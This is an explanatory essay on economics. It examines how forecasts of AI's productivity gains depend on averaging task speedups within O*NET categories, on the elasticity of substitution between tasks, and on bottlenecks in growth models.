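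## What is lost when speedups are averaged inside broad task categories?

A secretary who used to type plain memos and now produces elaborate ones with AI is still doing the same O*NET task, which also covers invoices, letters and financial statements. A forecaster with only one speedup and one share of working time for that task cannot see that she has moved from old work to new. METR thinks this probably makes Anthropic's forecast of 1.8 points a year too high, although weights based on old tasks would normally make a forecast too low.

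### From one request to a whole category

METR accepts that Claude may make people five times as fast at the particular tasks they bring to it, such as translating a paragraph into French or writing a memo from source material.

Anthropic matches each request to an O*NET task. The paragraph plausibly belongs under a task for interpreters and translators that covers legal documents, scientific works and news reports, and the memo under the secretaries' task. Each task has a share of working time, and the forecast applies the speedup from the matched requests to that whole share.

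Applying an average speedup to a whole category is valid only if the requests behind it represent everything in the category. They must be typical of contracts as well as paragraphs, and of the documents people wrote before AI as well as those they write now. Tamkin and McCrory assume that they are. They estimate that AI saves 87% of the time on paperwork such as memos and invoices. They note that this figure may hold only for the kinds of document that people bring to Claude, but they apply it to the other kinds too in the national forecast.

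METR doubts that the requests are typical, because people can shift within a category towards whatever AI does fastest. A translator might take on more short, informal texts, which need little checking, and fewer contracts, in which one wrong term can be expensive. If she translates for as many hours as before, the category's share of her time stays the same and does not show the change. The speedup on her requests is real, but it does not apply to most of the work she used to do in those hours.

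METR argues that with enough switching of this kind, an arbitrarily high speedup on the observed requests could produce an arbitrarily small gain in value. The logic is sound, but METR has not measured how much people switch within O*NET tasks and only judges that they probably do so a lot.

### When AI reaches only part of a category

A category's average speedup can mislead even if nobody changes what they do. Suppose a category fills 20% of working time, and AI makes a tenth of that work ten times as fast but doesn't speed up the rest. People use AI only for that tenth, so every chat shows a speedup of 10.

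Speedup applied to the whole category: 10^0.20 = 1.58, a gain of 58%

Speedup applied to the affected tenth: 10^0.02 = 1.047, a gain of 4.7%

If f is the fraction of the category's old hours that AI affects, the correct formula is

output with AI ÷ output without AI = β^(s × f)

The logarithm of the gain is s × f × ln β. A forecaster who leaves out f overstates this logarithm by a factor of 1/f, whatever the size of the speedup.

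These figures assume that people still spend the same share of their time on the affected work and so do ten times as much of it. If they keep their old mix of work instead, the correct gain is 1.8% and the mistaken one is 22%. In both cases, the mistaken figure is about 12 times the correct one.

Anthropic's forecast of 1.8 points a year shrinks in proportion to f, the share of the old hours that AI reaches in the categories Claude's users bring to it. The forecast falls to 0.9 points if f is a half and to about 0.2 if f is a tenth.

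The fraction has to be measured in hours, because jobs under one label can differ enormously in length. Tamkin and McCrory mention reports that take five minutes and reports that take five days, yet they use the median time for each category. Suppose a category contains nine five-minute reports and one that takes 40 hours, and AI cuts the short ones to a minute each and the long one to 32 hours. The median report then takes 80% less time, but all ten together take only 21% less. If AI instead cut the short reports to four minutes each and the long one to eight hours, the median report would take 20% less time and all ten together would take 79% less.

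### A better memo in the same hour

Suppose a plain memo takes an hour and is worth 100 units to the employer, while a polished memo takes ten hours and is worth 105. Without AI, an hour of work produces 100 units on plain memos but only 10.5 on polished ones, so the worker writes plain memos. AI then cuts the time for a polished memo to one hour. She can now produce 105 units an hour on polished memos, so she switches to them.

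Suppose a worker's chats show that her memos each took one hour with AI and would have taken ten without it, so the tenfold speedup is accurate. But she writes as many memos as before in the same number of hours, and each is worth 105 instead of 100, so the value of her memos has risen by 5%.

If memos are 10% of a worker's job, her total output rises by about 0.5%. A forecaster who applies the tenfold speedup to that whole 10% would predict a 26% gain (10^0.1 ≈ 1.26).

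The gap between the speedup and the gain can be arbitrarily large. If the polished memo would have taken 100 hours by hand, the speedup is 100-fold, but the gain on memos is still 5%. If we lower the polished memo's value from 105 to 101, the gain falls to 1%.

The polished memo is a Cadillac task, but it falls under an existing O*NET statement, so the forecaster multiplies its speedup by the pre-AI share of the work it replaced. If no O*NET statement covered the new work, the forecaster would have no pre-AI share to multiply by the speedup.

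The same chats are also consistent with a large gain. The worker's choice to write plain memos before AI shows only that a polished memo was worth less than 1,000, the total value of the ten plain memos she could write in the same time. In every row of this table, the measured speedup is 10 and she wrote no polished memos before AI.

| Value of a polished memo | Gain on memos | Gain in total output at a 10% share |
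|---|---|---|
| 105 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 200 | 100% | 7% |
| 500 | 400% | 17% |
| 900 | 800% | 25% |

If the polished memo is worth 900, the forecaster's estimate of 26% is nearly right. METR's argument therefore shows that we can't infer the gain from the speedup alone. To conclude that the gain is tiny, we would also need evidence that the new work is worth little more than the old.

The best evidence on that is weak because it comes from people's own estimates, and people have been bad at judging what AI does for them. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median reported change in speed was 3x, and the median changes in value were 1.4x to 2x. On a log scale, the gain in value was 31% to 63% of the gain in speed. If memos followed the same pattern, a polished memo would be worth roughly 200 to 430, and total output would rise by 7% to 16%, which is well below 26% but far above 0.5%.

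### Would finer categories help?

Finer categories would fix the first of these cases. A forecaster who split the category into the affected tenth and the other nine-tenths, and knew how many hours each took before the speedup, would get 4.7%. But O*NET doesn't list hours even at its current level of detail, so someone would have to collect them.

Anthropic's privacy rules also limit how fine the categories can be. Besides classifying chats by O*NET task, Appel and colleagues group similar requests from the bottom up, but they examine a group only if it has at least 500 chats from 250 accounts. Their forecast also drops any O*NET task with fewer than 200 chats. If they split a task with 450 chats into three equal parts, each part would have 150 chats and count as zero, so the forecast would fall even though only the labels had changed.

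The polished memo is a harder problem because, if plain and polished memos get separate categories, the polished ones had no share of time before AI. Weighting by the old time shares therefore gives zero gain from AI, while weighting by the new shares makes the worker ten times as fast at memos. The true gain, 5%, is between the two, so the finer categories only bring back the choice between uplift on old tasks and uplift on new tasks. That is still better than a single figure of 26% that looks as if it came from the old tasks.

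Epoch AI's study of Codex estimates hours for individual pull requests, but even data this detailed leaves much uncertainty. The detail matters because, as Epoch AI told its AI judges, a 500-line mechanical rename is quick, while a 60-line change to subtle logic can take a day. Epoch AI treats its results as an upper bound on the time saved because it can observe only what engineers built with AI. The estimates are also imprecise. Although the three judges ranked the pull requests almost identically, the highest estimate for the median pull request was 2.5 times the lowest.

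Even within one narrow kind of work, speedups vary between people. Seven METR employees using Claude Code in the same month had speedups ranging from about 1.5x to 13x. The one with the highest speedup averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, compared with 1.05 to 1.5 for the others. A category's average therefore depends on how many people run agents in parallel, as well as on which jobs they do. METR does not know whether the extra work from parallel agents is as valuable as the rest.

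There is also no correct level of detail for these categories. METR points out that dividing time into tasks is often highly subjective and that economics has no canonical way to do it. We could call the polished memo a new task that AI makes ten times as fast, or the old task done better. Under the second description, a memo still takes an hour, so the speedup is 1 and the quality has improved by 5%. Both descriptions are accurate, and the gain in value is the same.

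Splitting tasks as finely as possible does not solve this problem. No two memos are identical, so if every memo were its own task, nobody would have done any of today's tasks before AI, and the old and new work would have no tasks in common to compare.

O*NET has other limits that more detail would not remove. Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge that its task statements tend to leave out tacit knowledge, relationships and judgement under uncertainty. They add that the connections between tasks may matter as much as the time saved on each, and mention a trial in which AI saved no time on complete software features. Finer categories could miss more of these connections, since more of the job would consist of moving work from one category to the next.

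Some matches between chats and tasks are doubtful to begin with. Claude may classify a chat under a teacher's task of giving lectures, but Appel and colleagues concede that it is unclear how such a chat would reduce the time the teacher spends lecturing.

### Adjusting for failure

Appel and colleagues partly correct for this by adjusting for Claude's success rate, which they in effect use as a stand-in for f, the part of the task that AI affects.

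But the success rate comes from requests that people chose to make. In the category where AI helps with a tenth of the work, people might bring Claude only that tenth and succeed every time. The success rate would then be 100%, and the forecast would stay at 58%. With the 67% success rate from Claude.ai, the forecast would fall to 36%, still far above the correct 4.7%. The other nine-tenths of the work never reaches Claude, so its size can't be measured from the chats.

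Their measure of *effective AI coverage* has the same weakness. It is the percentage of a worker's day that Claude can perform successfully, based on how long each task takes and how often it comes up. This corrects some errors between categories. For instance, Claude's chats cover half of microbiologists' tasks but not the hands-on laboratory research that takes up the most time, so effective coverage is lower than the share of tasks covered. Within each category, the measure still relies on the requests being typical.

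Appel and colleagues also vary how easily tasks can replace one another, but this does not help either, because each O*NET task still has a single speedup.

### Affected tasks and affected instances

A better approach is to estimate separately how many tasks AI affects and how often people use AI for those tasks. In the nursing example from Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, nurses do each task on every ward and every shift, and the share of those millions of instances that involve AI grows as more nurses use it.

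Korinek and colleagues build the distinction into their formula. To a first approximation,

rise in TFP = labour share × share of tasks affected × share of their instances done with AI × gain per instance

where the gain is in logarithms and the share of tasks is weighted by what employers pay for them. For mid-2026, their middle scenario has AI affecting 14% of tasks and performing 10% of the instances of those tasks, with a gain of 0.35 on each:

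0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.35 = 0.3%

Ignoring the share of instances affected within each task, and so counting every affected task as fully affected, would give a result of 2.9%, which is too high by a factor of ten.

The 10% is an informed guess. The 18% of US firms that used AI in late 2025 employed about 32% of workers, but Korinek and colleagues chose a lower figure because firms that adopt AI use it for few tasks and only some instances of each. If all AI use took place in those firms, AI would be performing about 31% of the instances of affected tasks there. Using 31% as f in Anthropic's original calculation would lower the forecast from 1.8 points a year to about 0.55. That figure is very rough, and the share of instances AI performs could rise considerably as models improve and firms find more uses for them.

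Multiplying a measured gain by the share of instances that AI helps with can also make a forecast too low. Some trials measure everything a worker produces, including the work on which AI was no help. The customer support study, for example, counted problems resolved per hour. A gain measured this way already includes the unaffected instances, so multiplying it by that share discounts for them twice.

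The formula gives the same result whether AI performs every instance of 10% of tasks or 10% of the instances of every task. MIT Stone Center accordingly lists Korinek and colleagues' share of instances in the same row as Acemoglu's share of exposed tasks that are profitable to automate. But the two require different evidence, because Acemoglu's share depends on what it costs to automate a task and the share of instances depends on what workers actually do. The share of instances also has more room to grow. Once nearly every task that Claude can help with has appeared in some chat, the number of affected tasks can hardly rise, but people may still be doing most instances without AI.

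This approach handles the category that AI only partly reaches, but not the polished memo, because Korinek and colleagues assume that an instance done with AI is a poor substitute for one done without it. That assumption suits contract reviews, since a client who needs one contract reviewed has no use for two reviews of another. It fails for the two memos, where the reader needs only one. How much people switch within a category depends on which case is more common, and a single national average for all tasks cannot capture that difference.

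### Gains that the categories hide

Broad categories can also make AI look less useful than it is. If a forecaster treats plain and polished memos as the same task and measures only the time each takes, AI appears to have done nothing for the worker, even if a polished memo is worth 900. METR lists this among the reasons speed and value differ, since AI can make higher-value work possible without making anyone faster. Tamkin and McCrory add that their baseline is a professional who already has all the relevant context. AI also spares people without such a colleague from having to find one, pay them and explain the job.

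Trials can miss gains because of the tasks they leave out. Developers in METR's second trial kept back some of the work they most wanted to do with AI, whereas users bring Claude the work it handles well. Both samples could fall under the same O*NET statement, but neither gives the average speedup for it. METR also suspects that its first trial understated what AI could do because developers completed one issue at a time. If one person supervises three agents working at the same time on separate jobs, and each job takes an hour, the person spends only 20 minutes per job.

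Even a correct average can hide a gain. A tenfold speedup on a tenth of a category's work saves 9% of the category's hours, and so does a uniform speedup of about 1.1 times on all of it. If the category takes up 20% of working time and people keep the same mix of work, output rises by 1.8% in both cases. But if they can do more of whatever has become faster, the concentrated speedup raises output by 4.7% and the uniform one by 1.9%.

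Some evidence suggests that the spread also matters one level up, among the tasks in an occupation. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, estimated how closely the AI applications at each firm matched workers' O*NET tasks. An occupation's share of the firm's employment fell by about 14% when its average exposure was one standard deviation higher, but rose by 8% when its exposure was one standard deviation more unevenly spread across tasks. They explain the rise by workers moving their effort to tasks that AI had not taken over. Their data end in 2023 and mostly concern AI from before chatbots, and these results are for employment rather than productivity. Still, occupations with the same average exposure fared differently depending on how it was spread, so the average alone would have been a poor guide.

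They also found that firms asked for fewer of the skills related to exposed tasks in later job advertisements. Within the same occupation at the same firm, one standard deviation more exposure reduced demand for those skills by 4.5%. This is a reason to doubt the assumption behind both Anthropic's calculation and METR's criticism of it, that a category always keeps its share of working time.

### Measuring the work inside a category

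Surveys can show part of what happens within a category. In its *Claude at Work Survey*, Anthropic asks separately about changes in time spent and output volume for the same list of tasks. If people spend as long on a task as before but produce much more, they have probably found new uses for it, and an estimate based only on the old hours would be too low. But the answers range only from "significant decrease" to "significant increase", so we can't calculate a speedup from them. Counting output would also treat a plain memo and a polished one as equal.

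Researchers could estimate f and the speedup on old work by drawing a random sample of the documents an office produced before it had AI, then paying people to produce them again with and without it. Workers could not withhold the jobs they wanted to do with AI, and nobody could swap a hard document for an easy one. METR is considering experiments with fixed tasks for developers, although it has not said it would choose the tasks this way. A sample of old documents would still leave out those that people started to write only after they had AI. For those, researchers would have to ask the people who read the memos how much better a polished one is.

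## How much does the answer depend on whether tasks can replace one another?

Suppose an analyst spends four hours a week on memos, and AI makes her five times as fast at them. Her overall gain is 8.7% if she keeps her old mix of work, 17.5% if she still spends four hours a week on memos, and 40% if she finds enough uses for memos to fill 14 hours. The speedup and the share of her time that memos took before AI are the same in all three cases, and only the elasticity of substitution, σ, differs. When memos get 1% quicker relative to her other work, she writes about σ% more of them relative to that work.

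At σ = 0, her mix of work never changes. Below 1, tasks are complements, and a task that gets quicker takes up less of her week. At 1, the extra memos use up exactly the time that AI saves. Above 1, tasks are substitutes, and the quicker task takes up more of her week.

### One formula for every case

Economists usually describe this with a CES function, which combines amounts of work into output with one constant σ. If x₁ is the amount of other work and x₂ the number of memos,

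output = (a × x₁^((σ−1)/σ) + b × x₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where a and b reflect how much each kind of work matters. Cunningham assumes that the worker divides her hours so as to produce as much as possible. A speedup of β then multiplies the ratio of memo hours to other hours by β^(σ−1), and the ratio of memos to other work by β^σ. Putting the best hours back into the function, with and without the speedup, and dividing one result by the other gives

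output with AI ÷ output without AI = ((1 − s) + s × β^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

This is an average of two speedups, 1 for the other work and β for memos, weighted by their shares before AI. The value of σ determines the kind of average. At σ = 2 both exponents are 1, so it is the ordinary average, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. At σ = 0 both exponents are −1, which gives the fixed-mix formula. The outer exponent is undefined at σ = 1, but as σ approaches 1 the result approaches β^s, the Cobb-Douglas case. With perfect substitutes, where σ is infinite, the analyst does only the fastest task.

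| σ | Hours a week on memos | Memos a week | Aggregate gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 4.3 | 8.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 9.5 | 12.0% |
| 1 | 4.0 | 20 | 17.5% |
| 2 | 14.3 | 71 | 40% |
| Perfect substitutes | 40 | 200 | 400% |

Forecasters can use the middle columns to check their choice of σ. For example, an employer who can't use 71 memos a week from one analyst will not get the 40% gain.

### When σ hardly matters

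Cunningham points out that a forecaster can nearly ignore σ when the speedup is small or when AI speeds up almost everything. The table shows the aggregate gain in three cases.

| σ | Speedup of 1.1 on 50% of time | Speedup of 2 on 10% | Speedup of 5 on 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 5.3% | 317% |
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 6.1% | 343% |
| 1 | 4.9% | 7.2% | 361% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 380% |
| Perfect substitutes | 10% | 100% | 400% |

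With a speedup of 1.1, the gain is about 5% for any σ from 0 to 2. Perfect substitutes are an exception because even a slight speedup on one task makes the worker drop all the others. When AI makes 95% of the work five times as fast, output rises to between 4.2 and 5 times its old level, whatever σ is, because the worker has little slow work left to do or to switch away from.

σ therefore matters most when a large speedup applies to a small share of the work, and most current estimates of what AI does fit that case.

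### Correcting Hulten's theorem

Hulten's theorem ignores any change in a task's share. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, added a second term for that change. For one task, when people can move freely between tasks, their result gives

logarithm of the gain ≈ s × ln β + ½ × s × (1 − s) × (σ − 1) × (ln β)²

The added term is zero at σ = 1. It is tiny when β is close to 1, because it contains the square of a small number, and when s is close to 1, because 1 − s is then close to zero. For the analyst at σ = 2, it raises the estimate from 17.5% to 32%, still short of the exact 40%, so even the corrected rule is inaccurate for a speedup of 5.

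The correction is easier when the new share is known, because one can use Hulten's theorem with the average of the old and new shares. Baqaee and Farhi did this for the oil crises of the 1970s. From 1973 to 1980, world oil production fell 13% below its trend. Spending on oil was 1.8% of world GDP in 1972, so Hulten's theorem gives an output loss of 1.8% × 13%, or 0.23%. But oil users could not easily switch to anything else, and by 1979 they were spending 7.6% of world GDP on it. Using the average of the two shares, 4.7%, gives a loss of 0.61%, almost three times as large.

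Suppose the analyst's memo hours fall from 4 to 1.9, as they would at σ = 0.5. Memos then take up an average of 7.4% of her time across the two periods, and 5^0.074 gives a gain of 12.6%, close to the exact 12.0%. She can do this calculation from how she spent her time before and after the speedup, without knowing σ.

When inputs are complements, meaning they can't easily replace one another, losses are larger and gains smaller than Hulten's theorem implies. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that US total factor productivity (TFP) would have grown by 87% from 1948 to 2014 if each industry had kept its 1948 weight. It actually grew by 68%, because industries with slow productivity growth grew as a share of the economy's sales.

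### The ceiling for complements

If σ is below 1, the exponent σ − 1 is negative, so β^(σ−1) shrinks towards zero as the speedup grows. The formula then leaves a maximum:

highest possible output ÷ output without AI = (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

For a task with a 10% share, output can rise by at most 11% at σ = 0 and 23% at σ = 0.5. The 23% combines two gains of 11% (1.11 × 1.11 ≈ 1.23). The analyst gets the first from having all the memos she could use, even if she does no more of anything else, and the second from moving her four memo hours to other work.

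Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call tasks like the analyst's other work "weak links". In their model, output would stay finite even if machines supplied an infinite amount of every task but one.

How soon the ceiling restricts the gain depends on how far σ is below 1.

| σ | Speedup of 5 | Speedup of 20 | Speedup of 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 10.5% | 11.0% | 11% |
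| 0.5 | 12.0% | 17.5% | 20.8% | 23% |
| 0.9 | 16.2% | 30.0% | 45.6% | 187% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 34.9% | 58.5% | none |

At σ = 0.9 the tasks are still complements, but even a 100-fold speedup leaves the analyst far below the ceiling. Anyone who argues that bottlenecks will keep AI's effect small therefore needs evidence that σ is well below 1 and that s will stay small. At σ = 0.5, a task with a 50% share has a ceiling of four times the old output, so the ceiling rises quickly if AI keeps spreading to more tasks.

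### Shares from before and after AI

All these results use the share of time before AI. Someone who measures the share after AI has to reverse the calculation, and the effect of σ reverses too.

| σ | Gain if memos took 10% before AI | Gain if they take 10% after AI | Share before AI in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 40% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 26.2% | 20% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 10% |
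| 2 | 40% | 8.7% | 2% |

The last column shows why the order reverses. If the mix of work is fixed and memos still fill 10% of the week after becoming five times as fast, they must have filled 36% of it before, so the overall gain from speeding them up is large. If σ is 2, they must have filled only 2%, and most of today's memos are ones the analyst didn't think worth writing at the old speed.

A forecaster who uses the formula β^s, which treats the share as constant, gets 17.5% whether the share was measured before or after AI. With a share from before AI, this estimate is too low if tasks are substitutes and too high if they are complements. With a share from after AI, the errors are reversed. Cunningham states this rule for the simpler estimate s × (β − 1), but it fails for that estimate when speedups are large. At σ = 1.5, where tasks are substitutes, the true gain from a 10% share before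 AI is 26%, while s × (β − 1) gives 40%, which is too high rather than too low.

Knowing both shares solves the problem, because together they reveal σ. Let s₀ be the share before AI and s₁ the share after. Since the ratio of memo hours to other hours changes by a factor of β^(σ−1),

σ = 1 + ln[(s₁/(1 − s₁)) ÷ (s₀/(1 − s₀))] / ln β

If the analyst's memo hours rise from four to eight, σ is 1.5 and she has gained 26%. If they fall from four to two, σ is 0.54 and she has gained 12%. These estimates hold only if the speedup caused the change in her hours. A new manager who asks for more memos would make σ look higher than it is.

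There is little evidence on how AI changes people's use of time, and it is mixed. *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports that software developers who adopted AI spent less time on project management and more on core technical work. If AI mainly sped up the technical work, σ for these developers was above 1. But the clearest changes came from open-source projects, where people have unusual freedom to choose what they do, and traditional companies often reorganised very little. Hampole and colleagues found that firms asked for fewer of the skills AI could replace, which is weak evidence for a σ below 1.

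### Anthropic's range

In January 2026, Appel and colleagues recalculated Anthropic's growth forecast with different values of σ to allow for jobs like teaching, where AI can shorten lesson planning but not classroom hours. At σ = 1, the forecast stays at 1.8 points a year. It falls to between 0.7 and 0.9 at σ = 0.5 and rises to between 2.2 and 2.6 at σ = 1.5. Also adjusting for Claude's failures lowers the σ = 0.5 forecast to 0.8 points with the Claude.ai data and 0.6 with the API data.

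In these figures, σ = 0.5 means something different from what it means in Cunningham's. Appel and colleagues give the exponent in a footnote as (σ−1)/σ, while Cunningham's formula uses σ − 1. Their exponent is correct if workers keep the same hours on each task after AI speeds up some tasks, and Cunningham's is correct if workers can move their hours between tasks. At σ = 0.5, (σ−1)/σ is −1, which gives the fixed-mix result of 8.7% for the analyst instead of 12.0%.

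The table gives rough estimates of how much this matters, assuming that AI reaches the same share of every occupation. The ranges cover two cases: 11% of wages with a speedup of 5, as in METR's reconstruction, and 7% with a speedup of 12, which is closer to the API's narrower use and larger speedups.

| σ | Published forecast | Hours fixed | Hours free to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7–0.9 | 0.7–0.9 | 1.0–1.3 |
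| 1 | 1.8 | 1.7–1.8 | 1.7–1.8 |
| 1.5 | 2.2–2.6 | 2.3–2.6 | 2.5–3.2 |

The published figures match the calculation that holds the hours spent on each task fixed. Appel and colleagues say that when tasks are substitutes, workers can specialise in the ones AI speeds up most, but their formula doesn't account for workers moving hours to those tasks. If workers can move hours between tasks, bottlenecks at σ = 0.5 cut the forecast by about a third, rather than by half or more.

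Appel and colleagues vary σ only among the tasks within an occupation. Across occupations they use Hulten's theorem, so software developers keep the same share of national wages however productive they become. This simplification causes less error across occupations than it would within them, because whole jobs speed up far less than single tasks. If an occupation with 5% of wages becomes 1.44 times as productive, national output rises by 1.8% under Hulten's theorem and by 1.6% if occupations have to work in fixed proportions.

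### Where does 0.5 come from?

Many economists assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5. *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2024) bases that value on research by Anders Humlum. In *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics* (2021), Humlum studied Danish firms from 1995 to 2015 and estimated σ at 0.49. He knew of no earlier estimate of σ between the tasks that workers do.

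Humlum compared three groups of employees: production workers such as welders, tech workers such as engineers, and everyone else. At σ = 0.49, when engineers' pay rises by 1% relative to welders', firms cut the number of engineers relative to welders by about half a percent. Estimating σ is difficult because when a group becomes more productive, its pay rises and firms also have a reason to employ more of them. To address this, Humlum uses each firm's wages and staffing from the year before, which can't reflect unforeseen productivity changes.

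This evidence is careful, but it is about a different question. Knowing that a factory needs both welders and engineers doesn't help much in predicting whether an analyst who can write memos faster will write more of them. The data also end years before chatbots arrived.

Jones and Tonetti also base their choice of 0.5 on estimates of σ between capital and labour, which mostly fall between 0.4 and 0.7. These should be higher than σ between tasks, because a firm can also replace labour with capital by giving a machine a task that a person used to do. So they conclude σ between tasks is probably 0.5 or lower.

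Their other evidence is that computing power has become vastly cheaper, yet the share of US business income that pays for computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. If tasks could easily replace one another, that share would have risen. This is good evidence that σ is below 1, but not that it is 0.5. Suppose computing became ten times cheaper over those years (an invented round number). The formula for inferring σ from two shares then gives 0.84. At σ = 0.5, the share would have dropped to 1.4%. The true σ could be lower than 0.84, because computers also took over new tasks, which pushed their share up.

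Cunningham guesses that language models mostly speed up substitutes, because much of what he does with them is work he would otherwise skip. This is one person's impression, but it concerns the tasks people actually use AI for, while Humlum's evidence on welders and engineers does not. None of this evidence is strong enough to settle on one value of σ, so a forecast that reports only one, whether 0.5 or 1, is incomplete.

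### Narrower tasks, longer periods

There may be no single value of σ, because it depends on how finely one divides the work. Writing memos and attending meetings are probably complements, since each is of limited use without the other, while two templates for the same memo are close to perfect substitutes. Baqaee and Farhi describe the same pattern in the economy, where industries are mostly complements but firms within an industry are mostly substitutes. If AI makes one translation agency faster, it can win customers from its rivals and grow a great deal, but if AI makes every agency faster, they can grow only as far as people want more translation. Studies that compare firms with and without AI can therefore overstate how much a whole industry can grow.

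An employee gains less from writing memos faster if her job description fixes four hours a week for them than if she can rearrange her week. At σ = 0, where tasks cannot replace one another, she gains nothing with fixed hours, because she writes 20 memos instead of four but her other work can use only four. If she could move her hours, she would gain 8.7%.

Even four years may be too short for much of this adjustment. Baqaee and Farhi's measure of how much US industries' shares of sales vary over four years is 0.27 in the data. Their model gives 0.267 if workers cannot move between industries and 0.176 if they can move freely. This comparison is suggestive at best, because it assumes that only productivity changes move the shares.

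Over a longer period, an economy can become more flexible than any firm in it. For example, two law firms might each follow a fixed procedure. For each contract, one uses an hour of checking AI output and an hour of ordinary legal work. The other gets poor results from AI and uses four hours of ordinary work. If each handles half the contracts, lawyers across the two firms spend one hour checking AI output for every five hours of ordinary work. If checking becomes cheaper, the first firm can cut its prices and take three-quarters of the contracts. Lawyers then spend one hour checking for every 2.3 hours of ordinary work, approximately, although neither firm has changed its procedure.

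Houthakker showed in 1955 that firms that each use inputs in fixed proportions can together behave like a Cobb-Douglas economy, with σ = 1. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) apply his approach to AI in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. In their model, every firm has σ = 0, but firms differ in how well they can use AI. Together, the firms behave like a CES function of three inputs: the labour that checks AI output, other labour, and capital. Demirer and colleagues assume that σ between these inputs is below 1, and their result holds for any such value, so it is not evidence for a particular one. The result also requires strong assumptions, including that all firms organise their work identically. Still, it is a reason not to assume from one office's rigid procedure that the whole economy is equally rigid.

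The order of the steps matters in their model of a single firm, which raises a different problem for σ. Suppose a data scientist uses AI to fetch data, analyse it and draft a report. Each step succeeds 90% of the time, and each attempt takes 10 minutes to check. If she checks every step, the work takes an average of 33 minutes (3 × 10/0.9). If she lets AI run all three and checks only the report, it takes 13.7 minutes (10/0.9³), even though she has to start again whenever a step fails. At a success rate of 50%, checking only the report would take 80 minutes and checking every step would take 60.

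Suppose she could do the analysis herself in 8 minutes. That is quicker than the 11 minutes AI would need for that step alone, but it breaks the chain and raises the total to 30 minutes. So AI should do the analysis even though she is faster at it. The value of speeding up one step depends on the steps around it, which a single σ for all tasks cannot represent. Demirer and colleagues find some support for this in data on how people use Claude. Among workflows with the same share of steps that AI could help with, people use AI for fewer steps when the suitable ones are scattered.

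### When σ changes along the way

Even for one worker and one task, σ may change as the task gets faster. In Cunningham's gold example, σ is low at first and becomes high only once gold is about as cheap as steel. For large time savings, he therefore prefers to use the whole demand curve rather than a single σ. He also sketches a model without σ, in which people either do a task or skip it.

Inferring σ from two shares is also unreliable if σ changes. Suppose the analyst spends four hours a week on memos both before AI and after it has made them five times as fast to write. Memos take 10% of her time in both cases, so the formula gives σ = 1 and a gain of 17.5%. But her hours on memos may have changed in between and then returned to four, in which case σ was not 1 throughout.

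| As memos get faster | Hours on memos at the start, halfway and at the end | Aggregate gain |
|---|---|---|
| New uses come early, then run out | 4 → 8 → 4 | 26% |
| σ stays at 1 | 4 → 4 → 4 | 17.5% |
| New uses come only once memos are very quick | 4 → 1.9 → 4 | 12% |

"Halfway" means a speedup of 2.2, because 2.2 × 2.2 is about 5. In the top row, σ is 2 up to that point and 0 afterwards, and in the bottom row the order is reversed. The gain is larger when new uses come early, because memos then take up more of her time while most of the speedup is still to come.

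The gold example resembles the bottom row. If AI does too, a σ calculated from time shares before and after AI will overstate the gain. To find out, researchers would have to observe people at intermediate speeds, which Cunningham's proposed delay experiments would allow. If σ can vary, the speedup of 5 and the two 10% shares narrow the analyst's gain only to between 8.7% and 40%.

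## Do slow tasks still hold back growth when AI keeps automating more of them?

A calculation based on Hulten's theorem adds up the gain from a given set of tasks, so it leaves out what happens if machines take over more tasks every year. Economists study that with growth models, in which slow tasks keep limiting output as long as people have to do them. Economists disagree mostly about how long that will be. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti simulate US growth that rises slowly to 2.5% a year by 2075 under one set of assumptions. Under another, incomes in the simulation become infinite around 2060, meaning that growth speeds up until the model no longer applies.

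### What a growth model adds

In a growth model, machines take over a task when they can do it more cheaply than workers. Firms invest part of the extra output in more machines, and another part funds research. Research also consists of tasks, so automating them speeds up the discovery of ideas that improve the machines.

The gain from automating a task also comes after the firm switches to a machine. Suppose a task costs a firm $100 a day in wages, and the cost of doing it by machine falls by 4% a year. The firm switches when the machine costs $100 a day, so it saves nothing that day. Ten years later the machine does the same work for about $66. Jones and Tonetti prove more generally that gradual automation adds nothing to TFP at the moment of the switch, and that the whole gain comes from machines improving afterwards.

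For US private business from 1950 to 2023, they estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Capital earned about 35% of income, so this added 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.3 points a year, to TFP growth. TFP grew by 1.2% a year, so the combined contribution of people's own improvement and everything else was slightly negative. If firms had kept doing by hand everything they did by hand in 1950, at least 87% of that growth would have been lost, even with machines improving as fast as they did.

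### Why the last tasks matter so much

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made the bottleneck argument about AI in a 2019 paper. As Jones and Tonetti summarise it, bottlenecks may limit how much automation increases growth, but growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

A simple case shows why "fully" matters. Suppose people do all the work at first, and machines then take over one task after another. The machines cost nothing and can produce unlimited output, and workers move to whatever tasks remain. The ceiling that limited the analyst's gain from instant memos then applies to the whole economy. The table shows this ceiling as a multiple of the original output.

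| Share of the work left to people | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times |
| 5% | 20 times | 72 times | 400 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 720 times | 10,000 times |
| None | no limit | no limit | no limit |

At σ = 0.3, automating the first 90% of the work multiplies output by 27, and automating the next 9% multiplies it by 27 again. Output would therefore less than triple if AI stopped at half of all tasks, however good the AI was, but it would rise enormously if AI reached nearly all of them.

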